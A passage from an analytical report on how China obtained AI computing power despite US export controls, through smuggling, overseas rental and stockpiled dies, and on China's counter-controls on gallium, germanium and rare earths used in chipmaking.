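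TSMC stopped the deliveries in late 2024, after a laboratory found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, set stricter customer checks for contract chipmakers and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Huawei had lost access more than four years earlier.

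The memory control came 26 months after the first controls on finished chips. It took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with parts of the package, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Huawei had plenty of time to stockpile memory, and that stock has lasted about two years.

### Diversion through third countries

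Estimates of chip smuggling depend on guesses about what investigators have missed. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI tried two methods of estimating chip smuggling. One starts on the export side, with chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion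 and corporate fraud.

The estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China depends most on the detection rate. If 80% of the allegedly smuggled chips reached China, they amount to about 226,000 H100-equivalents. The true total would be 282,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.3 million at a rate of 10%.

The other method looks at resellers inside China, where reselling the chips is legal and sellers have to be visible enough to find customers. It multiplies the number of resellers by the chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own deliveries. The export-side method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the resale method gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

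ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000 for the same period. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of their method.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. For 2026, *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade. The category also includes ordinary servers, but servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers reach that price. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips.

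SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip drew 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, that would be over a million chips. This is well above Epoch AI's median estimate, but SemiAnalysis's figure also covers most of 2026.

Four years after the first controls, no rule has fully closed this channel. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after the sale, but give them no way to do so. Enforcement still has some effect on price. Expansión cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices doubled within a few months in 2026.

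### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently use them in someone else's data centre. An October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether that covered renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

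From May 2025 it was also unclear whether the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to buy chips outright. The Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) describes how Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that such purchases had always needed a licence. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved.

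Estimates of how much computing power China rents vary even more than estimates of smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives about 1.2 million for November 2026, roughly a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it has in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of the total at more than a third, and it now calls its numbers illustrative.

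About 94% of the overseas computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Sites there and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents from January to October 2026. Data centres like these take longer to set up than a smuggling route, but they are much easier for a government to find.

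### The forecast for 2027

Before the United States acted on rental, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's computing power would come from overseas rental by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the total rises from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Rental rises from 1 million to 2.8 million, which would be 43% of the growth. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million. If all the rented and smuggled chips are American designs, legal imports would be about 2.3 million and Chinese designs about 3.1 million.

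The forecast thus assumes that Washington would not restrict rental and that legal purchases would remain substantial. Its assumption about smuggling is low, since 7% of 8.8 million is about 600,000, less than Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled by the end of 2025. In a separate calculation for 2026, IFP assumed that smugglers would take 4% of planned American output, or 276,000 chips, close to the 220,000 implied by the trade figures.

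### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived.

The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores about 15,840, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Capacity in linked data centres counts together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a customer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading work across them.

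Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. And it makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad, which they could still do before if the manufacturer certified that a chip fell outside the controls. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to the Financial Times.

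Computing that a customer uses only to recommend products or videos needs no licence, and this exemption could be large. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, whose short-video apps depend on recommendations. If officials interpret the exemption loosely, much of the rented capacity might stay available. The rule also does not clearly cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it vigorously.

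The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording covered rental from the start, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

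Suppliers reacted at once. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Oracle had already cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns.

China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the understandings between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and threatened unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

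US curbs on overseas computing may affect the Chinese developer Moonshot soonest. Its major releases now come about six months apart, and the interval could grow to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing, according to a person familiar with the company. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* also cites an analyst who says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers do. If computing power determines how often Moonshot releases models, doubling the interval would mean that it does about half its computing abroad. But the longer interval is a worst case from a single anonymous source, and Moonshot may still get licences.

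Another developer, Zhipu, is behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model, which was due in November 2026. A source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions may not be the only cause, because American companies had also begun to block Chinese developers from training on their models' output without permission.

### How much time each channel bought

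Rental and smuggling bought China time in the sense that it reached a given level of computing power sooner than it would have otherwise. If a channel provides a share s of the total and the total doubles every year, then

months bought = 12 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s))

IFP forecasts that China's total will nearly double in 2027, so annual doubling is a reasonable assumption. If the total grew by 50% a year, each figure below would be 1.7 times as large.

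| Channel | H100-equivalents | Share of China's total | Months bought | How long it stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800s ordered for 2023 | 32,000 | unknown | unknown | about 1 year |
| H20s | 220,000 | 12%, end of 2025 | 2 | about 1 year |
| Stored dies and memory | up to 1.2 million | up to 26%, late 2026 | up to 5 | over 4 years for dies, 2 for memory |
| Diversion, to end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 20–57%, end of 2025 | 4 to 15 | still partly open |
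| Rental | 1.0 to 1.2 million | 22–33%, late 2026 | 4 to 7 | about 4 years |

The shares for 2025 leave out rented computing. Those for 2026 use IFP's total, except that the upper figure for rental is ChinaTalk's share of the clusters suitable for advanced training. The totals are uncertain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

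The months cannot be added up, because buyers who lose one channel move to another. Demand for smuggled chips rose while the H20 was unavailable in 2025, and the November rule gives companies that rent chips a reason to smuggle them.

ChinaTalk's more detailed model gives a similar result. For every 10% of China's rented computing that the rule stops, China's computing power for advanced training falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The model's headline delay of six months would therefore require the rule to stop a bit more than half of the rented computing. The quality of Chinese models might fall behind by less than that, since developers can copy methods that others have already found.

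### Did access abroad slow replacement at home?

A Chinese developer with a limited budget can rent Nvidia chips now or spend months adapting its software to Huawei's. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between near-term progress on models and resilience to sanctions. Most chose near-term progress. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. Each company that chose Nvidia left Huawei with fewer bug reports and less software. Developers that have already adapted to Chinese chips will now have a head start over those that relied on renting.

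The Chinese government evidently took the risk seriously, because it restricted H20 imports in 2025 as soon as the United States allowed them again. Investors expect Chinese chip designers to benefit as foreign channels close. When Washington tightened its rules for overseas subsidiaries in mid-2026, Morgan Stanley said in a note on Reportify's *Tracking China's Semi Localization* (2026) that the change could create a new market for Chinese AI chips.

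But Huawei can benefit from extra orders only if it can fill them. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that Huawei's production will fall well short of Chinese demand even at its peak, so American chips add to China's total and displace almost none of Huawei's. The price of the Ascend 950PR rose by a third during 2026, which supports the claim that Huawei cannot meet demand. Shortages of memory and wafers limit its output, and renting chips in Johor did not slow CXMT's work on HBM or SMIC's work on yields.

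Access to foreign chips therefore probably slowed the development of replacement software but had little effect on the number of Chinese chips, at least from 2024 on. The effect is harder to judge in earlier years, when Huawei's chips were weaker and a larger guaranteed market might have led to earlier investment.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* has modelled how much the answer matters. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms in 2030:

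| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rental allowed through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But if strict enforcement caused Chinese production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be five times under either policy. The United States would still have a larger lead in the meantime, which in Rhodium's strict case is 12 times in 2027 instead of 6. Controls on finished chips and rental are unlikely to speed up Chinese production that much, because memory and chipmaking tools limit it more than demand does.

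## China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths since 2023

The United States restricts exports of finished chips and the machines that make them. China has responded with controls on metals that enter the supply chain much earlier. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and has about 99% of the capacity for separating heavy rare earths. AI processors contain almost none of these metals, but the machines that make the processors and some of the parts around the processors need small amounts.

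### From licences to a truce

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. According to *Chained to China*, a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, this was retaliation for the American chip controls of October 2022. China responded much faster in December 2024, when it banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States on 3 December, one day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them.

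China announced its broadest rules on 9 October 2025. They covered five more rare earths and would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export any product if Chinese rare earths or Chinese processing technology accounted for more than 0.1% of its value. Officials would have reviewed licence applications for rare earths used in advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in South Korea, and China paused the rules before most of them had taken effect.

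| Control | Began | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | in force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users | December 2024 | in force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | in force |
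| Wider rare earth rules | October 2025 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for Japanese military purposes | January 2026 | in force |

On 9 November 2026, China extended its pause on the October rules, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, it extended the pause on its ban on metal exports to the United States. The tariff truce also runs out on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that the extension lasts only two months and leaves China's control system in place.

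American companies could legally buy gallium again from November 2025, after an 11-month ban, but they still needed a licence for each purchase. The truce did not change the licence requirement for yttrium, one of the seven rare earths China restricted in April 2025. Applicants must name the final user, which also shows Chinese officials how foreign supply chains fit together.

### How much of each metal chipmaking needs

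| Material | In the AI processor | In chipmaking machines | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | little or none | little or none | power, radio and laser chips |
| Germanium | milligrams per wafer | lenses for carbon dioxide lasers | infrared cameras, optical fibre |
| Yttrium | little or none | coatings inside etching tools | coatings in jet engines and gas turbines |
| Scandium | little or none | little or none | radio filters in 5G phones |
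| Neodymium, dysprosium, terbium | little or none | magnets in motors and wafer stages | car motors, wind turbines, weapons |

Germanium is the only one of these metals that AI processors need directly. Chipmakers mix it into the silicon of some transistors to help current flow faster, and CSIS describes the amounts as minute. Suppose every wafer carried a solid layer of pure germanium 50 nanometres thick, which is more than real chips contain. The layer would weigh

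707 cm² × 0.000005 cm × 5.3 g/cm³ ≈ 0.019 grams

The 15 million wafers TSMC shipped in 2025 would then hold about 280 kilograms of germanium. S&P Global estimates world demand for the metal at 343 tons. Even if the deposition tools wasted nine tenths of the germanium, TSMC's needs would have been less than 1% of world demand, and it could easily outbid camera lens makers for that amount.

Gallium is used in other kinds of chip. Gallium nitride switches make power supplies smaller and more efficient, including some in data centres, and gallium arsenide is common in radio chips. Silicon can do some of this work, but less efficiently. Some companies are replacing gallium arsenide with indium phosphide, which is also used in many of the lasers that send data between servers. But this switch still leaves them dependent on China, which refines about 70% of the world's indium and has required licences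 for some indium products since February 2025.

Chipmaking machines are a more serious weakness. In an etching tool, the plasma that carves the wafer also wears away the tool's walls, and loose particles can ruin chips, so toolmakers protect the parts with yttrium oxide. EUV light sources depend on carbon dioxide lasers, and similar lasers cut wafers and drill holes in chip substrates. Ordinary glass blocks their infrared light, so many of their lenses are made of germanium. Lithography machines also need strong magnets to hold and move the wafer stage.

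After a fab loses one of these supplies, its etching tools keep working until their coated parts wear out, and its lasers until a lens needs replacing. A shortage delays new machines first, because they cannot ship without these parts.

### Stocks, prices and detours

Many buyers stocked up as soon as China announced the export licences in 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) concludes that this early warning and shipments through other countries kept the immediate damage from China's later ban on exports to the United States modest. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries.

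Gallium prices rose sharply. Gallium sold for $420 a kilogram in China in October 2024, according to the US Geological Survey's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025). By early March 2026 it traded at about $2,100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* (2026). In June a buyer for Japan's electronics and chip industry paid $2,925, according to Fastmarkets prices reported by the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos.

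By November 2026, gallium and some rare earths had become far more expensive outside China than inside it. A ton of yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million in Europe, about 125 times the $9,144 it cost in China (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*). Dysprosium cost about 20 times as much abroad, gallium 12 times and terbium 8 times.

A ton of yttrium oxide sells for over a million dollars more outside China than inside it. Smuggling would have narrowed this gap if it were easy, so China probably enforces these controls much better than it enforced its 2010 rare earth quotas. Since then, Beijing has merged more than 100 rare earth producers into a few state-controlled groups, according to USCC. In December 2024 it applied its export ban to goods resold from third countries for the first time, and it warned South Korean manufacturers of possible penalties. According to 王, some Chinese suppliers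 hesitate to ship even with a licence because they fear the goods will reach a forbidden user.

The United States received 17 tons of yttrium products in the eight months after China imposed controls in April 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before, according to Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*. Two North American coating companies had to pause production temporarily, and one turned away smaller customers to save material for jet engine makers. Reuters found no effect on the output of engines or chips as of February 2026. Shipments recovered only briefly, to about 60 tons of yttrium oxide in March, and there were none in May or June.

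#### Japan since January 2026

Japan has suffered the most severe cut. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's military. The wording left civilian trade open, and a Japanese official told Reuters the ban was "symbolic". But China's trade data show that it had sent Japan no dysprosium, terbium or unmixed yttrium since the start of the year, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, published in July.

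Japan's imports of yttrium oxide from China fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026. Its total imports fell by about 70%, to 294 tons. Other countries therefore supplied about 93 tons in those months of 2025 and 276 tons in 2026. The extra 183 tons replaced about a fifth of the lost Chinese supply. Even that may overstate the new supply. The head of the mining company Aclara thinks much of the yttrium sold outside China left the country before the controls.

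The cut has also hurt Chinese customers. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026. It planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material in Japan and sell the coating material to Chinese chip equipment makers. By August it had no coating material to spare for China and was considering closing the office. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production had not been affected.

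The evidence on Japan's germanium supply is mixed. A South Korean maker of laser equipment told ETNews' *중 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (2026) that its Japanese lens supplier began the year with about a year's stock of germanium and had almost run out by December. Lens deliveries that used to take a year at most now reportedly take three to four years. Yet trade data published in July showed no significant change in China's germanium exports to Japan. Exports may have fallen later in the year, or China may have refused licences to particular companies while supplying others. The claim about stocks comes from one unnamed person, although the article also reports delays at other makers of laser equipment.

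#### Recycling and substitutes

Industrial users have found ways to use less germanium. One optics company halved its use in 18 months by switching some products to other materials, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026). Zinc selenide, zinc sulphide and special glasses can replace germanium in some infrared lenses, but the lenses have to be redesigned. Other customers buy germanium before they have finished a design, to make sure they have it.

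Recycling has added little to the germanium supply. The American company Lattice Materials reuses germanium from its crystal production, and Belgium's Umicore is helping to recover more of it from mining waste in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In China, scrap comes from optical fibre and lens factories in small amounts through many channels, according to SMM's *Supply-demand pattern unchanged, germanium prices continue to consolidate on a strong note*. Germanium's price in China rose almost 15% between early August and early October 2026, so the metal is fairly scarce even there.

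### Gallium without new mines

Gallium is mined only as a byproduct of other metals. Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in hot caustic soda, which also dissolves the gallium in the ore. The gallium builds up because the refinery reuses the liquid. To recover it, the refinery treats some of the liquid with a resin or solvent that binds the gallium, then washes the gallium out and extracts the metal with an electric current.

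Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium per ton, and a refinery needs roughly 2.5 tons of bauxite to make a ton of alumina. A refinery that makes a million tons of alumina a year therefore handles about 125 tons of gallium. If it recovers 40%, it produces 50 tons a year, the same amount the Greek company METLEN plans to produce annually by 2028. Countries outside China use about 700 tons a year, so 14 such refineries could meet their demand.

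Several countries already know how to produce primary gallium. Germany stopped producing it in 2016, Hungary in 2015 and Kazakhstan in 2013, as Chinese output grew. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) lists only Japan and Russia as producers outside China, while the previous year's edition also included South Korea. China has also restricted exports of its gallium extraction technology, so newcomers have to revive older methods or develop their own.

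The bigger obstacle is that the price could fall. Gallium costs 9 to 10 times as much as it did in 2023. At $2,500 a kilogram, METLEN's 50 tons would bring in $125 million a year. At a tenth of that price, they would bring in $12.5 million, which might not cover the plant's running costs. China could cause such a fall at any time by issuing more export licences.

The table compares what plants outside China can make with what companies have announced. The amounts are S&P Global estimates reported by Kitco in September 2026, and the 2030 demand is calculated from the shares in those estimates.

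| | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Supply outside China, 2026 | about 5 tons, with capacity for 20 by the end of the year | 31 tons of metal |
| Demand outside China, 2026 | about 700 tons | about 210 tons |
| Capacity outside China if projects succeed, 2030 | 386 tons | 126 tons |
| Demand outside China, 2030 | about 1,100 tons | about 260 tons |
| Part of that demand left uncovered, 2030 | 65% | 52% |

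By the end of 2026, more than three years after the first licences, plants outside China will be able to make about 3% of the gallium their customers need. The announced projects would raise this to 35% in 2030, but demand is growing by 12% a year, so the shortfall would still grow slightly, from about 680 tons to just over 700. The germanium shortfall would shrink by about a quarter. These figures assume every project succeeds. METLEN has only reached pilot scale, and the larger projects in Australia, Canada and India have yet to reach full commercial production. The consultancy Project Blue counts germanium differently. It estimates that China had 68.6% of world supply in 2025, which would put supply from other countries at more than 100 tons.

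Supply outside China has grown more slowly for gallium than it did for rare earths after 2010, even though gallium needs no mines. Rare earth mines outside China added about 4% of the world market each year. Gallium has been slower partly because China never cut off most buyers. It approved many licences in 2023 and 2024, so customers had little reason to sign the long contracts that a new plant needs. The gallium price outside China more than doubled between the start of 2025 and March 2026, and companies announced several of the main projects only in 2026.

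New supplies of yttrium will take until 2027 or 2028. The Japanese trading company Sojitz expects more yttrium from Lynas's plant in Malaysia in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and Lynas plans to make it there by 2028. The French company Solvay has arranged to process rare earths from Brazil, but shipments are not expected until 2028. In November 2026, USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide, made at a demonstration plant in Colorado. According to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* (2026), these were samples for a customer to test.

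### Helium without an embargo

The war in Iran cut off a large part of chipmakers' helium supply in 2026. Qatar, which produces more than a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas, halted output around the start of March. The Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its helium, was also effectively closed.

Fabs use helium to cool wafers and find leaks because it conducts heat well and doesn't react with other chemicals. Many of these steps have no substitute for it. Liquid helium slowly boils off in its containers, so companies cannot build up large stocks as they did with gallium. Samsung and SK hynix watched their inventories closely, while other manufacturers began to approve additional suppliers and stopped ordering materials only just before they needed them.

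Wang (2026) reports in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that by the end of July, five months after the halt, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption by switching quickly to American helium. This worked mainly because the United States already produced a lot of helium and nobody blocked its sales. Chipmakers can also pay far more than buyers who use helium for less valuable purposes, such as party balloons and some kinds of welding. Neon was similar in 2022, since producers elsewhere could expand and fabs could use less. But Asian fabs now depend more heavily on one country for helium, and the war shows how quickly such a supplier can stop deliveries.

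### Months of leverage, years of replacement

The American policy writer Dean Ball takes an optimistic view of China's controls in *Tough Rocks*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional days after the October 2025 rules. He argues that China will not keep its leverage for long because companies produce more when buyers suddenly need it, as they did with face masks, which were scarce in early 2020 and plentiful a few months later. CSIS makes a related argument from the neon shortage, that governments and companies are more likely to adapt to export restrictions than to give in.

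Masks are a poor comparison for separated rare earths because many factories could make masks with simple machines, and buyers tested them far less than a chipmaker tests a new material. The first yttrium samples made in the United States came about a year after Ball's forecast, and by then the price in Europe had risen from $270 to about $1,150 a kilogram. Ball also wrote that private companies could not solve the problem alone and that governments should guarantee minimum prices, so the forecast depended partly on policy.

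The evidence for China's leverage comes from 2025. *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (Jackson, 2025) reports that carmakers paused production at some plants within weeks of the April controls because they could not get magnets. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says the controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war. As part of the truce, Washington suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. USCC had identified that rule as one cause of China's October controls.

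The two governments also traded tariffs and other concessions, so nobody can say exactly how much the minerals contributed. But the timing is persuasive evidence that they mattered, because car factories stopped long before a new magnet plant could have opened. Jacobs reports in *The world is running out of yttrium* that estimates of yttrium stocks outside China in late 2025 ranged from one to twelve months of use. The first large new supplies are due more than two years after the April controls, so even buyers with a full year's stock would depend on Chinese licences for another year or more.

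This kind of pressure has limits. China's restrictions on Japan have lasted 11 months without ending the dispute over Taiwan, and China's chip industry has lost some Japanese coating materials as a result. China extended the suspension of its metals ban even after Washington tightened its rules on renting AI chips in November 2026. If Beijing fully restricted exports of the metals, foreign plants would also get the high prices and long contracts they have lacked.

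Government support could weaken China's leverage without another crisis. The US Defense Department has guaranteed the rare earth company MP Materials $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, two magnet metals, for ten years. At China's August 2025 market price of $88, the government would pay the company the $22 difference on each kilogram. China could no longer bankrupt the company by flooding the market. Low prices helped bankrupt the previous owner of its mine. The consultancy CRU says gallium producers outside China will probably need similar guarantees. Project Blue's founder, Jack Bedder, thinks buyers can substantially reduce their dependence on China within five years but are unlikely to end it.

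If China's ban on gallium exports to the United States returned on 28 January 2027, the United States would produce almost no primary gallium itself. American buyers could route purchases through other countries, as they did in 2025, but at prices several times higher than when the first ban began. AI processors would be among the last products affected.
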